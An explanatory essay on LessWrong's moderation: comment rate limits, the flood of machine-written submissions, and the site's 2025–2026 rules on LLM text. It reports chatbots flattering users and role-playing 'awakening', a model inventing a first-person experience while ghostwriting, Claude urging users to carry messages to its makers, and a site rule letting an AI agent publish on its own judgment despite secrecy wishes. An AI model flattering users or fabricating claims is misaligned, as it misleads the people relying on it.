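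A year later Mara has 300 karma. Of her last 20 comments, 18 have 1 karma each, and the two newest have −10 each, again from four people. Her recent karma is −2, so she may write three comments a day, at least an hour apart. If her next comments earn 2 karma each, four of them are enough to free her. But if nobody votes on them, each one pushes an old upvoted comment out of the 20, and her recent karma falls. After k such comments, for k up to 18, it is

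(18 − k) − 20 = −2 − k.

Under the limits in the table, she is restricted to one comment a day after the third unvoted comment, and to one every three days after the thirteenth. The two bad comments take about a month to drop out of the count, although she has done nothing wrong since. If the escalating limits don't apply to anyone with positive total karma, as Arnold wrote in the note, she can still post three comments a day, and the bad comments drop out in about a week.

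The user bhauth described this trap in *pro tips*, after a few strong downvotes from one person had apparently gotten bhauth limited. The post's partly sarcastic advice was never to reply to a foolish comment on your own post and, once limited, to write things that nobody will vote on until the bad comments drop out of the 20. Arnold had noticed that people could do this, and warned that moderators would probably manually impose a harsher limit on anyone gaming the system. After complaining, bhauth was no longer limited.

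### The dispute of April 2024

The moderators also continued to set some limits themselves. Gerald Monroe, a prolific commenter who was under a limit, examined more than a dozen other restricted accounts in *What's with all the bans recently* (Monroe, 2024). Many of the restrictions seemed to belong to a single wave of three-week limits. Monroe thought almost all of these users were sincerely trying to reason well, and three of them averaged more than 2 karma per comment. Monroe objected that the moderators gave no warning and cited no offending comments, whereas most websites tell people which rule they broke.

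A moderator called kave explained that the team was trying a new rule. It flagged people who had received several downvotes, probably five, from users with more than 1,000 karma on comments whose scores were already below zero. Kave and Habryka reviewed each case and limited about 60% of the people flagged. Kave didn't think the rule had "an amazing track record", and conceded that the team should probably have built a way to tell users why they had been manually limited.

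Habryka defended the whole wave. He judged users by their effect on the site's discussions and paid little attention to their effort, because a sincere person can still be a poor fit for LessWrong. Even harmless comments can make the good ones harder to find. He thought the team owed newcomers very little but owed established users an explanation and a chance to argue, and he admitted that it hadn't done enough to provide one. He had spent many hundreds of hours giving people individual feedback and found that it rarely helped the second or third time, except with teenagers and people still learning English.

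Monroe had received some feedback. A year earlier, moderators had written that most readers didn't seem to find Monroe's comments helpful, and that nearly 1,000 karma from nearly 900 comments was not a good sign. Bloom also gave an example, in which Monroe had argued that a danger might not happen but hadn't said how likely it was. Monroe called the feedback "astonishingly vague" and pointed out that the limit had come before any warning. A bystander who had asked for evidence read the messages and concluded that the moderators had given Monroe feedback. The complaint is stronger for the other users, since kave confirmed that they were shown no reason when they tried to comment.

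### How close a severe limit is to a ban

Habryka preferred limits partly because a limited user can still complain in public and answer comments on their own posts. He read a cap of one comment every three days as "please comment primarily on your own posts". This works for someone whose posts people want to discuss, but not for a newcomer with negative total karma, because the automatic limit of one comment a day also applies to comments on their own posts.

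For people who mainly comment, the strictest limits are close to a ban. At one comment a week, a discussion is usually over before they can reply a second time. Monroe told the moderators in 2023 that one comment a day with no end date was effectively a ban, and that a new account would be treated better. A moderator answered that opening a new account to escape a limit would be grounds for a permanent ban. Bloom wrote in April 2023 that some of the limits were "80% of a ban without feeling to us moderators like that". He noted that bans had come with a public explanation and an end date, which the early limits often lacked.

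Moderators reported that they could reverse a limit with little fuss, whereas a ban quickly turned into a bitter dispute. But a penalty that feels minor to the person imposing it gets less scrutiny, and moderators may use limits on people they would never have banned.

### Votes and unpopular opinions

One commenter on Arnold's original proposal feared that limits triggered by votes would let a small group silence people. Anyone with a strong vote could search for users whose recent karma was low and downvote them below the threshold. Even if nobody did this, people who expected downvotes for an unpopular view would have more reason to keep quiet.

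The minimum number of downvoters was supposed to prevent this, but Arnold later conceded that it didn't work well. People who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when most readers like their work, and after that one strong downvote can be enough to trigger a limit. New users have even less protection, because the rule for negative total karma has no minimum number of downvoters. By the published list, one downvote can cut a newcomer with no karma from three comments a day to one, although a moderator assured one complainant that a single downvote can't limit anyone.

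Arnold's main defence was again that LessWrong rewards good dissent, such as a critique of MIRI that was for a long time one of the site's most upvoted posts. In Arnold's experience, people who complained of being downvoted for disagreeing had usually argued badly or ignored the standard replies. But Arnold observed that poor comments usually gain some karma if they agree with the consensus and lose some if they don't. A careless writer who disagrees with the consensus can therefore face stricter limits on commenting than an equally careless writer who agrees with it.

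Monroe had expected the limited users to be people who doubted that AI would be catastrophic, but found plenty who shared the moderators' fears. Monroe's survey is therefore some evidence that the moderators were not simply purging dissenters. However, it was small and informal, and Monroe still thought that at least one person had been limited for a reasonable opinion about AI.

A single unpopular comment would be less likely to trigger a limit if the rules considered how many comments readers disliked as well as total karma. One user suggested using the median karma per comment. Someone with 19 comments at 1 karma and one at −25 has a recent karma of −6, low enough for a limit of one comment a day, but a median of 1. Arnold agreed that a single unpopular comment shouldn't trigger a limit. A commenter on the EA Forum proposed requiring about two thirds of the votes to be negative, and having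 a moderator review the case before limiting anyone with a moderate amount of karma.

### Whether limited users improved or left

The team has not published how many users improved, gave up or waited out their limits. In the 2024 discussion, one moderator said the overall effect seemed fairly minor and was hard to separate from other changes. Another thought the automatic limits handled most cases well, and suggested asking whether good contributors now enjoyed the site more.

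One user blamed their limit on their own April Fools' joke and didn't contest it, while another said they had stopped participating because of a limit. Monroe noticed that many restricted users never wrote the 20 further comments that would have replaced their old ones. This suggests that some had left, though not necessarily because of the restrictions.

Escaping a limit doesn't prove that someone's writing has improved either. One user who regained full commenting rights said that sympathetic readers had gone back and upvoted years of the user's comments. Arnold replied that this might amount to voter fraud. To find out whether limits help, the team could compare people just below a threshold with people just above it, by having someone rate both groups' comments from the following months without knowing who was in which group.

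## Recognising the kinds of machine-written submissions

Rate limits only restrain people who have already published something on LessWrong. In 2025 the harder work was reviewing the queue of first posts, because language models had written much of it. The moderators had to learn to recognise this text, which kept changing.

In 2023 the typical machine-written submission was a pasted chatbot answer. Bloom's scale of quality, published that April, put "come from a human" just one level above spam. One regular later argued that anyone who wants ChatGPT's opinion of a comment can paste the comment into ChatGPT, so a user who does it for them adds nothing. This regular also thought that a comment should never take much less effort to write than its readers will spend reading it.

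### Claims that a chatbot had woken up

From spring 2025, many newcomers wrote that they had discovered something inside a chatbot. In July Arnold wrote that these newcomers typically presented themselves as case studies of people who had found an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a language model. Their evidence usually came from prompting the model to play an AI that was becoming aware of itself, and their posts generally looked machine-written too.

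Other newcomers submitted theories. One post, which the moderators rejected as LLM-generated, suggested that intelligence is "not an object, but rather a flow" that arises from connections and recursion. It consisted of short headings, each preceded by a pushpin emoji, and a list of ideas such as "fractal cognition" and "fluid logic". The author didn't define any of these terms or describe anything that would count against the theory. The post ended by asking readers whether intelligence can exist in isolation.

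Emoji are a poor clue in the long run. According to OpenAI's release notes, a January 2025 update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, use more emoji, and early testers found that a March update made it use fewer. The vocabulary lasted longer. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through at least hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners might have "awakened" a chatbot. Lopez kept finding spirals, recursion and alchemical symbols, and considered the triangular ones an especially good sign that an "awakened" persona was involved.

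LessWrong's moderation log from mid-2025 shows the openings of ten rejected posts. The moderators rejected seven for relying too heavily on a language model, two for being difficult to evaluate and one because it wasn't clearly written by a human. One of the seven, "At the Civilizational Threshold", still had the hash signs and asterisks that chatbots use to mark headings and italics, so the author had probably copied it straight from a chat window. It opened with a note saying that a human had written it and had used ChatGPT only for editing and summarising.

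Some other openings read as if a person had typed them. One began with a request for a picture of a toasted sandwich, which had led over four weeks to much larger questions. The moderators' standard reason for rejection also covers work "otherwise reliant" on a model, so they could reject a post because a chatbot had done the thinking, even if the author had written the sentences.

### How many arrived

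Arnold put the number of new users with awakening posts at 10 to 20 a day in July 2025. A table by Mushkatblat suggested a lower average of about 8 a day in the previous month, up from less than 1 and still rising. The lower figure puzzled Arnold, because the team had about 30 new users to deal with every morning and seemed to reject more than half of them, and probably more than three quarters, for machine-written slop.

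| Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|
| About 8 a day | Mushkatblat's average for June 2025, posts only |
| About 80 a month | Comments, which the table left out |
| 10 to 20 a day | Arnold's rough estimate of new users who reported an awakening |
| 30 a day, often nearer 60 | All new users waiting for a decision, including any left over from days when the team put the job off |

If the table counted the same kind of submission as Arnold did, the figures mostly agree. Eight posts a day is about 240 a month. The 80 comments bring the total to 320, or 10 to 11 a day, which is at the bottom of Arnold's range.

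The queue was longer because it also held newcomers who wrote about other things, with or without a chatbot. Three quarters of 30 users is 22 or 23 a day, so awakening claims would have been about half of the machine-written total. Arnold suspected that the larger figures combined several groups of users, and the log supports this. At least four of the ten openings describe an AI-related system or framework, but others are about economics, three-dimensional time, and consciousness in quantum physics. On another occasion Habryka linked to 12 obviously machine-written posts from the previous 12 hours and said there had been more, which is a rate of at least 24 a day.

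### Checking the jump in March 2025

In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure published a graph of rejected posts per month, which showed a jump in March. In the caption, Habryka attributed the jump to the release of the "super sycophantic GPT-4o".

GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, but the version that OpenAI withdrew for being too agreeable came later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates that version's rollout to 24 and 25 April 2025 and the start of its withdrawal to 28 April, so it can't have caused anything in March.

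An update of 27 March is a more likely cause. Lopez blamed it after finding almost no cases of the full pattern before January 2025, a few over the next few months, and a sudden increase at the start of April. Users also blamed a feature released on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations, but it came too late to have started the increase.

Even a release on 27 March is late to explain a jump in March's total. The new version was available for only five days of that month, and Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025) reported that paying users got it first, with free users to follow over the next few weeks. To double the month's rejections, it would have had to raise the daily rate about sevenfold during those five days.

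The update explains a rise in April much better, so Habryka may have meant the increase from March to April. Rejections can also rise because moderators become stricter, and the team published a new rule on machine-written text in late March. Habryka was probably right that GPT-4o contributed a lot to the increase, but the version that became notorious for flattery was released too late to have started it.

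### Why they came to LessWrong

Arnold suspected that chatbots were telling people to post on LessWrong. To check, a user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such material, and all of them included LessWrong in their suggestions. ChatGPT also named the Alignment Forum.

The test covered only six conversations. The user reported two with Grok and one each with ChatGPT and a free model on another site, all without a personal account. The other two, with Claude and GPT-4o, were on accounts where the user had mentioned LessWrong before, which may have influenced the answers. If chatbots named LessWrong only 60% of the time, all six conversations would still include it about one time in twenty. If only the four anonymous conversations are counted, the true rate could be below 50% without making the result very surprising. The test also doesn't show how many people followed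 the advice.

Other evidence suggests that a fair number of people submitted something after a language model sent them to LessWrong. Habryka believed that language models were sending the site "hundreds to thousands" of people every day. If the number was 1,000 and only 1% of them submitted something, that would be 10 submissions a day. LessWrong is an obvious suggestion for someone with an unusual idea about AI, since it is easy to join and doesn't require a degree.

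One commenter was alarmed that a single website was getting 10 to 20 people with these beliefs a day and inferred that there must be a vast number elsewhere. Another pointed out that chatbots were recommending LessWrong in particular to them, so the total can't be estimated by scaling up LessWrong's count according to the site's size.

Many other places also received more machine-written work. In August 2025 engrXiv, an online archive where engineers post papers before peer review, reported that its monthly submissions had grown from an average of 60 to nearly 200. If engineers were still sending about 60 papers of their own, roughly 70% of the new total was extra. Other archives reported similar growth. Chatbots' tendency to favour LessWrong may explain why it got so many awakening stories, but people were already submitting large amounts of machine-written work elsewhere.

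The archive engrXiv received fewer than seven papers a day and had a much shorter queue than LessWrong, but it relied on volunteers, who were burning out. It also paid to host each bad paper that got through and to register a permanent identifier for it. The archive announced closer checks on anything that looked machine-written and said it might ask authors without an institution to prove who they were. It was reluctant to do this because good engineering research can come from outside universities, and it expected to delay some legitimate papers.

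LessWrong couldn't easily copy the identity check, because many of its regulars write under pseudonyms. The check would also miss most of the problem, because people who believe they have awakened ChatGPT are usually real people who can prove their identity.

### How a chatbot's agreement becomes a belief

Arnold wanted a standard post to talk such people out of the belief. The user JustisMills wrote one that month, *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025). It addresses readers whose chatbot has chosen a name for itself (often Nova), thanked them for waking it, or helped them develop a profound theory of AI alignment. Its explanation begins with how companies make chatbots.

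A language model first learns to predict how any passage of text continues. To do this well, it picks up small clues about who is writing and what they want. At this stage, a model given the words "chili recipe" might continue with a list of other recipes, as a web page would. Its developer then trains it to respond as one consistent character and give answers that people rate highly.

After this training, the model is good at predicting what a user wants and supplying it. It claims to have woken up when a user asks leading questions about its hidden self, and it plays an admiring assistant to someone who writes like a lone researcher close to a breakthrough. Each answer encourages the user to ask a more leading question, which gives the model more evidence of what the user wants.

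One person quoted in the essay had assumed, as a working hypothesis, that the chatbot was conscious, "asking leading questions" and getting leading answers without noticing. This person had no history of mental illness, but about a week after first using the chatbot had a psychotic episode that lasted a week and a half. JustisMills thought few readers were at risk of anything so severe, but that many would overrate their own ideas.

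OpenAI's account of the April update supports the part about ratings. The company had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI released the update partly because people who tried it beforehand liked it.

Praise from such a model is nearly worthless as evidence, because the user would have got it anyway. Suppose that 1% of ambitious amateur theories are any good, and that a chatbot praises 99% of the good ones and 95% of the bad. The probability that a theory is good, given that the chatbot has praised it, is

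(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 1.04%.

In 2025, JustisMills had the impression that models rated anything more coherent than a 3 out of 10 as "good". Weeks of enthusiasm from a model have moved the odds that an idea is good from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 96. Asking a model to be brutally honest didn't help, since it would then attack every idea, which is no more informative than praising every idea.

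A commenter from AE Studio, a company studying whether AI systems have experiences, thought the essay came too close to treating the whole thing as delusion. In the company's unpublished experiments, suppressing a model's deception-linked features made it more likely to claim to have experiences, and strengthening them made it deny having any, which is the opposite of what one might expect.

JustisMills had guessed that the models weren't lying and was glad to hear it. AI might still be conscious, JustisMills replied, and the essay was meant to dispute only the idea that a particular user had brought the consciousness about. JustisMills thought that if ChatGPT is conscious at all, it is probably about as conscious when helping a teenager with geometry as it is in that user's chats. The person from AE Studio wasn't sure, since unusual prompts might put a model into an unusual state, but agreed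 that random people's chats with ChatGPT were poor evidence.

### Ways to check an idea

JustisMills advised people to stop using the chatbot for the project, write out the idea themselves in a few sentences, and show it to other humans. Saying how carefully they had used AI would not help, because so many bad manuscripts included a similar statement. People who weren't fluent in English could have a model fix obvious typos, but JustisMills thought LessWrong's readers would forgive broken English more readily than polished chatbot prose.

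In September 2025 the user eggsyntax published a companion piece, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, for people who believed that they and a chatbot had made a discovery. It suggests three steps:

1. Give the work to a different, up-to-date model that has no memory of you. Don't reveal that the work is yours, and decide beforehand how much its answer will count.
2. State a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, publish the prediction in advance and run the experiment.
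3. Write the shortest and clearest account you can, and ask people for comments.

It also warns against taking a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain why the criticism is wrong.

The first step seems to conflict with JustisMills's view that models are bad judges. It may still work better than asking the original chatbot, because a model that isn't told whose work it is reading has fewer clues about which answer would please the user. But the suggested prompt mentions that some people have fooled themselves, which could push the model towards criticism. A cautious user could also submit a sound paper and a worthless one in the same way. If both get the same verdict as the user's own work, the verdict doesn't show whether that work is sound.

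A commenter objected to the second step, pointing out that plenty of real science has no hypothesis or experiment. The commenter would first ask whether the author knows the current state of the field. Eggsyntax mostly agreed but kept the step, fearing that anyone already fooled by a chatbot would seize on an exception.

In one of LessWrong's standard rejection notices, the moderators warn that language models tend to agree with people "regardless of what you're saying". They say that a newcomer whose rejected post presents ideas about philosophy, physics or AI developed in long conversations with a language model will most likely never get a post on that topic accepted. They suggest trying something much narrower.

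### Experiments that look real

By about March 2026 Arnold was seeing far fewer awakening posts, possibly because the chatbots had changed. Lopez had traced the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o, which stopped being ChatGPT's default model when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, according to Futurism's *Mirror Mirror*.

A more sophisticated kind of submission had replaced them. The author would report that they and ChatGPT had spent months on machine-learning experiments. They might have disabled part of a network to see what changed, a method called ablation, or altered the residual stream, the running signal that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Often the author said that their degree was in another subject but that they had made a reasonable effort to check the work.

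Arnold found that these posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting or how it related to anything people on LessWrong were discussing. The moderators couldn't agree on whether the work in a couple of them was legitimate.

Moderators can no longer learn much from the fact that a post sounds expert. Until recently, a newcomer who used a term like "residual stream" correctly had probably studied the subject. Suppose that 10 of 100 newcomers understand their topic, and 9 of those 10 sound expert. If 5 of the other 90 also sound expert, a post that sounds expert has a 64% chance (9 out of 14) of coming from someone who understands the topic. Once chatbots help 60 of those 90 sound expert, the chance falls to 13% (9 out of 69).

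The moderator therefore has to examine the work itself, checking whether the experiment measured what the author thinks it did, whether the result has a more mundane explanation, and whether someone has already published it. Only a person who knows the field can answer these questions, and they can rarely do so quickly.

Habryka estimated that the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day on the obvious cases, which came to about a dozen posts, or roughly 25 to 75 seconds each. If three of the dozen each needed 40 minutes of expert reading, the job would take over two hours. In 2025 the team redesigned its moderation screen, which cut processing time by about 40%, but a better screen does little to help moderators understand an experiment.

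Leaving the decision to readers wouldn't solve the problem either. Arnold had already seen posts that were clearly machine-written slop get about 20 karma. The moderators also can't safely reject all the experiments on sight, because some may be sound, especially as the models improve.

One commenter argued that the team needed a way to measure a submission's quality, and that knowing whether a machine wrote it was no substitute. The commenter reasoned that LessWrong presumably wants essays from junior researchers in programmes such as MATS, even if a model helped a great deal with the writing, but not from an outsider who had the same help.

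To show how useful a model could be, the commenter added a version of the same comment by Claude Opus 4.6, which would have taken about a tenth of the time to produce. Arnold found it almost empty compared with the original, and another reader lost interest. The commenter hadn't checked the text because it looked good enough at first glance. After reading it properly, the commenter agreed with the two readers and withdrew much of the argument. The commenter now thought heavy use of AI might be an acceptable sign of low quality, at least for a while.

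Another commenter warned that if the site treated these posts as student work, they could crowd out the beginners who learn from feedback. LessWrong had accepted weaker essays from beginners because comments help them improve. Machine-written posts might soon be as good as those essays or better, but their submitters wouldn't benefit from feedback in the same way.

### Messages for Claude's makers

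Arnold later met another kind of newcomer. Twice in one week, new users wrote that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had told them it was important for it to speak to its creators, and the users asked for help getting the message onto LessWrong. Usually they also had a philosophical treatise that they said Claude had written. Some of them named Claude Opus 4.7, and Arnold was fairly sure that this version was the cause.

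Arnold still thought this was role-play and didn't expect to let these users post freely. The people behind the ChatGPT awakenings had seemed pleased that something out of science fiction was happening to them, but these users seemed worried and wanted to do the right thing. Arnold felt worse about telling them only that there was nothing to worry about and that they shouldn't post machine-written text.

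Someone suggested sending these submitters to a separate website, where researchers could also study their messages in one place. Arnold feared they would reinforce one another's misunderstandings there.

Arnold also thought it possible that some future model really would try to reach its makers, and that the change from role-play to genuine attempts would be gradual. How seriously to take a plea for contact depends on how the subject came up. A moderator can learn very little from one that follows a user's conversation with a chatbot about existence and consciousness. Arnold would take the plea seriously, though not necessarily literally, if the chatbot made it unprompted when the user had only asked for a web app.

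## Writing and enforcing a rule on machine-written text

By one moderator's estimate, LessWrong was receiving four or five machine-written posts a day in spring 2025. The team had published a policy on such text that March. A user who read it thought it mostly described what the moderators were already doing. Its central idea had already appeared in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a proposal for LessWrong on Gwern.net, which would have required people to improve a model's text before posting it, unless they were presenting it as a sample of what a model writes.

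### The rule of 2025

LessWrong's policy allowed established users to write with a model's help if they added significant value to its output and vouched for everything in the result. They had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. As a rough guide, the team asked for at least one minute of work per 50 words, or 30 minutes for a 1,500-word essay. Authors also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant.

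Raw output could go in a collapsible section, a box that stays closed until a reader opens it. The author had to label the section, and the post had to make sense without it. Authors could use one to share an unedited chatbot conversation from their research. Posts about how models behave could also quote bad output, as long as the author named the model, described the prompt and had something substantial to say about the result.

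First-time writers may not submit any text written by a model. The team seems to have added this ban later, because the opening of a copy of LessWrong's policy archived in April 2025 does not include it.

The team also wrote rules for AI agents that might read the page. An agent can help write a post, but a human partner must put in substantial thought and vouch for the result, and the main author must be an existing human account. An agent may post alone only if it has information that isn't widely known and has carefully concluded that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely. This applies even if someone wants the information kept secret. The team thought the exception was most likely to apply to a very advanced model that the public didn't know existed.

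One commenter objected that an AI should also be able to speak up for animals or for itself. Another replied that many people care about both, so such a post would benefit humanity too. The section on AI agents is still in force.

### Enforcing it

A user who estimated that Claude did 40–50% of their thinking asked the moderators about two comments they had posted in the same discussion. The comment written with Claude had 13 upvotes, while the one the user wrote alone had only the user's own upvote. A moderator preferred the comment written alone and thought the other might have earned a warning for sounding like a chatbot.

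Another user had scored over 90 on the TOEFL English test but still relied on a model to check grammar and technical terms. This user felt the policy shut out good ideas from other cultures. A moderator agreed the loss was sad but said non-native speakers were, at worst, back where they had been before language models. If the team made an exception for them, it would also have to investigate who qualified. The moderators gave the same answer to people who mentioned ADHD. Another non-native speaker didn't share the complaint and suggested risking a few grammar mistakes or asking a person to read the draft.

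In March 2026 the team admitted that the ban on chatbot style had made the policy a "de-facto ban" on using models to write. Even if an author checked every fact and spent an hour on revisions, the text would usually still sound like a chatbot. The moderators had enforced the policy fairly consistently against newcomers but "very inconsistently" against everyone else. The team blamed its moderation setup but gave no details. One likely reason is that approved users' posts went live without review.

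### The rule of 2026

LessWrong introduced a definition of LLM output along with a new text editor. The definition covers text that a model wrote, even if a person later revised it, and text that a person wrote but a model substantially edited. It excludes code, text that a model only lightly edited, and text that a person wrote using facts or arguments found with a model's help.

All LLM output in a post must go into a collapsible section or an LLM content block, which has a header naming the model. Everything else must be the author's own writing. The software now automatically rejects posts that score above a certain level on the site's detector, even if the author is an approved user, and the team lowered that level at the same time. The detector doesn't score text inside the blocks, so an established user can publish a post that is almost entirely LLM output. A newcomer who tries this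 will probably fail first-post review.

One moderator called the new policy almost strictly more permissive than the old one. The written rules support this, since authors may now publish chatbot prose if they mark it. But an approved user who had been posting such prose unmarked without consequences now faced a rule that the site enforced.

The team left "substantially" undefined and wrote, "We'll know it when we see it." In the comments, Habryka clarified that a model may suggest changes to a few scattered sentences, but if it rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs, the result counts as LLM output.

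The team also wrote that an author who "borrows language" from a model is no longer writing their own text. One user wondered whether this covered using a model's three-word description of a mental state. Another feared having to avoid models altogether, in case one came up with the best term for something. A moderator explained that the team meant whole phrases, such as the headings chatbots often write, and encouraged people to talk to models a lot while working on a post.

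Many readers had trouble seeing the blocks, which differ from ordinary text mainly in their typeface. One reader missed the block that Claude had written in the announcement and nearly complained that the announcement broke its own rule. An editor of Gwern.net had tried a similar contrast there and often failed to notice it. Habryka wanted a subtle design. He thought a prominent box would discourage authors from using models or admitting that they had, and that curious readers could find the header within seconds.

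In August 2026, LessWrong's page for the 2025 policy still linked to these rules as the latest version, so the team seems not to have changed them by then.

### Four sample posts

Here is how the rules apply to four ways of producing a post:

| How the author works | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Writes the post, then has a model fix the grammar and suggest changes to a few sentences | Ordinary text |
| Dictates the post, then has a model transcribe it and remove the stutters | Ordinary text, if any further editing by the model is light |
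| Gives a model some notes, has it write a draft and revises the draft | LLM output |
| Has a model look for facts and objections, then writes every sentence alone | Ordinary text |

The written definitions settle all of these cases except dictation, which Habryka ruled on in the comments. In the third case, it makes no difference whether the author spends ten minutes or ten hours revising, though the moderators may agree in advance to let a particular post appear without blocks.

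Some readers worry most about the fourth. One cared much more about whether a model had supplied the facts than about who had chosen the words, and wanted authors to flag any such facts they hadn't verified. Another cited a post on solar storms that the moderators had curated. Its author had used language models for research, and an outside expert later judged its plasma physics mostly wrong. A moderator conceded that the post probably had too many errors but still thought that its main argument was sound and that most complaints about the use of models were misplaced.

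A third reader compared the problem to careless Googling, since the author is to blame either way. This is true, but the new definitions lack the 2025 policy's instruction to leave out anything the author hadn't verified. Under the 2026 rules, an author can write up a model's mistake in their own words without needing a block.

### Why it matters who wrote the words

The team based the new policy largely on *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay by the user TsviBT. The essay begins with two people who think in different ways but publish identical texts. TsviBT thinks this difference matters to readers, even though they see only the words, because people read to find out what an author believes and how the author came to believe it.

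An author who asserts something stakes some reputation on it. Readers remember who was right about which subjects and use that to decide whom to trust. They can also ask the author what a term means or which alternatives were rejected. If a model wrote the text, the author may have no answer, or may reread the text and realise they disagree with it.

Readers also want to trace claims back to their source. In TsviBT's example, Bob and Carol both speak badly of Alice, but both are relying on what Eve told them. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 50%, and people who look into it are three times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. One person's assertion raises the probability to 75%, and a second, independent one raises it to 90%. If both people copied the claim from the same model, the probability should stay at 75%, even assuming the model is as reliable as a person,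 so a reader who takes their posts for independent work will be too confident.

TsviBT asks what an author hopes to gain by publishing a model's text. If the text contains nothing surprising, there is little reason to post it. If it contains something surprising that the author hasn't investigated, they don't know whether it's true. If they have investigated it, TsviBT argues, they could write something better themselves. The last step is the weakest, because someone can understand a subject well and still write slowly or in poor English.

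TsviBT also says that the language models of 2025 had nothing like a mind behind their words. The moderators didn't want to depend on this premise, and for their purposes it was enough that the named author hadn't written the text. The essay eventually reaches the same conclusion, because even a model with a mind would be giving its own testimony, not the author's.

If so, the argument should also apply to human ghostwriters. On the EA Forum, Dawn Drescher pointed out that busy senior researchers sometimes talk through a topic with junior colleagues, who then write it up, and asked why an AI ghostwriter deserved more attention. A junior colleague who understands the subject well can at least notice a gap and ask about it, whereas a model often fills the gap with something plausible.

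One LessWrong moderator, who often writes with a model's help, was arguing with someone about near-death experiences when the model continued his side of the conversation with the claim that he had been through at least five. This would have strongly supported his argument, but it was false. He said that smaller inventions of this kind happened all the time and were easy to miss. Habryka is particularly worried about phrases like "I was surprised by", which describe an experience that perhaps nobody had. The team also warned that when models edit a text, they add qualifiers and swap words, which can change how confident the author sounds.

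Readers don't need testimony for some texts. One critic imagined a future model that proves a theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and then explains the proof in English. Readers could rely on the computer's check no matter who wrote the explanation. But few LessWrong posts make claims that a computer can verify.

### Neel Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, often dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the recording with samples of his earlier writing, and then edits the result. He asked whether he would have to put whole posts in a block, since he read the definition of LLM output as covering several of his most popular posts. He said that if the rule had applied when he wrote them, he would have broken it or published on his own blog, because he expected readers to see a block and think "slop". He preferred a tag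 showing how much a model had contributed to a post.

Habryka hadn't thought of dictation when considering the policy, but decided to allow it if the later editing was light. He also allowed a model to suggest moving a section. He rejected the tag for partly machine-written posts, because a reader who knows only that a model wrote half of a post can't tell, for example, whether the author really felt the surprise it describes.

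Nanda then suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a post as if they had written every word. Habryka didn't trust people to judge this correctly. Newcomers made the same declaration every day in posts that were mostly slop, and users with high karma also got it wrong, though less often. He offered to check heavily edited posts for authors who contacted the team before publishing.

Other moderators told Nanda that the four posts he had linked to looked fine and that all scored 0.0 on the site's detector. This left the rule less clear, because some of the four probably fit the written definition of LLM output. Nanda had described the models' help as substantial and his own editing as anything from light to heavy. One commenter was bothered by the implication that the real rule was whatever the software and Habryka could detect. Another expected conscientious people to obey the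 written rule while others quietly saved time by breaking it.

One participant in the discussion said they had never noticed a good piece of writing that relied heavily on a model. This is limited evidence, because a reader might not notice a model's contribution to a good piece. Someone else said that Jan Kulveit mixed his own text with a model's and that his posts had nearly always been valuable, even though a few sentences sounded like a chatbot.

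### More stigma or less

Arnold would have gone further than the other moderators. Arnold thought more than 75% of LessWrong's users would be making a mistake if they relied on a model for a significant part of their writing. The exceptions were people who had written several posts with over 100 karma, or obviously could. Arnold also had a different reason for caring, which was that people who publish a text implicitly promise that each statement in it is interesting and belongs in the conversation, whether or not it expresses their own opinion. Text written by a model often falls short of that.

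Arnold wanted the blocks to look like quotations so that someone skimming the site wouldn't mistake them for the main text. This would probably have led authors to publish less LLM output openly. It would also have given them more reason to leave such text unmarked, as Habryka feared, and the site would have had to depend more on its detector.

Another user thought the rule already went too far and would drive good automated research to other sites. A researcher might spend weeks guiding a model through a study of AI alignment and then have to publish it under the same label as slop. The researcher would also have to persuade people to look at the study, which takes different skills from doing it well. This user would have accepted models writing up to 10% of posts to find out what they could do.

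A moderator answered that nothing stops people from doing research with models, and he was sure that models had done much of the work behind a recent experimental study on LessWrong. The restriction applies to the write-up, which researchers can still write themselves. He also thought that models couldn't yet do alignment research on their own, and certainly not so cheaply that the main expense would be having an expert check the result and write it up. He was judging the models of early 2026, so his assessment is now out of date. He was also less worried because he thought autonomous alignment research was more than 80% likely to come first from the AI companies, which have no trouble getting attention.

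Other critics think a site should judge posts only by their quality. One wrote in 2025 that they would want to read a machine-written post if it was as good as a human one and credited the model as its author. A moderator replied that this might work in theory, but that people who can't write well usually can't tell whether a model has written well. Readers can also ask a model for an essay tailored to what they want to know, whereas human writing is scarce.

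Arnold judged the best machine-written submissions to be about as good as the bottom quarter of LessWrong's content. The moderators would prefer not to publish that quarter, and let it in mainly because checking it properly would take too long. Arnold guessed that machine-written posts would have to be at least as good as the top half of the site's content, and perhaps the top quarter, to be worth accepting in large numbers. This argument depends on the quality of the posts and the time checking takes, so it will weaken as models improve, unlike the argument from testimony.

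### How often a flag is wrong

The moderators can't read every submission closely enough to decide who wrote it. The redesigned moderation screen cut processing time by about 40%, but a tripling of submissions, as in 2025, still means 80% more work (3 × 0.6 = 1.8). Software therefore makes most of the rejections for machine-written text. In early 2026 a user searched the public log and found only about a dozen manual rejections of this kind in six months.

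How far anyone should trust such software depends on whose posts it checks. Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Suppose also that models write 70% of newcomers' posts and 5% of approved users' posts. These rates are invented, but they show the problem:

| Per 1,000 posts | Newcomers | Approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written posts | 700 | 50 |
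| Machine-written posts caught | 665 | 47.5 |
| Human posts wrongly flagged | 3 | 9.5 |
| All flags | 668 | 57 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 0.4% | 17% |

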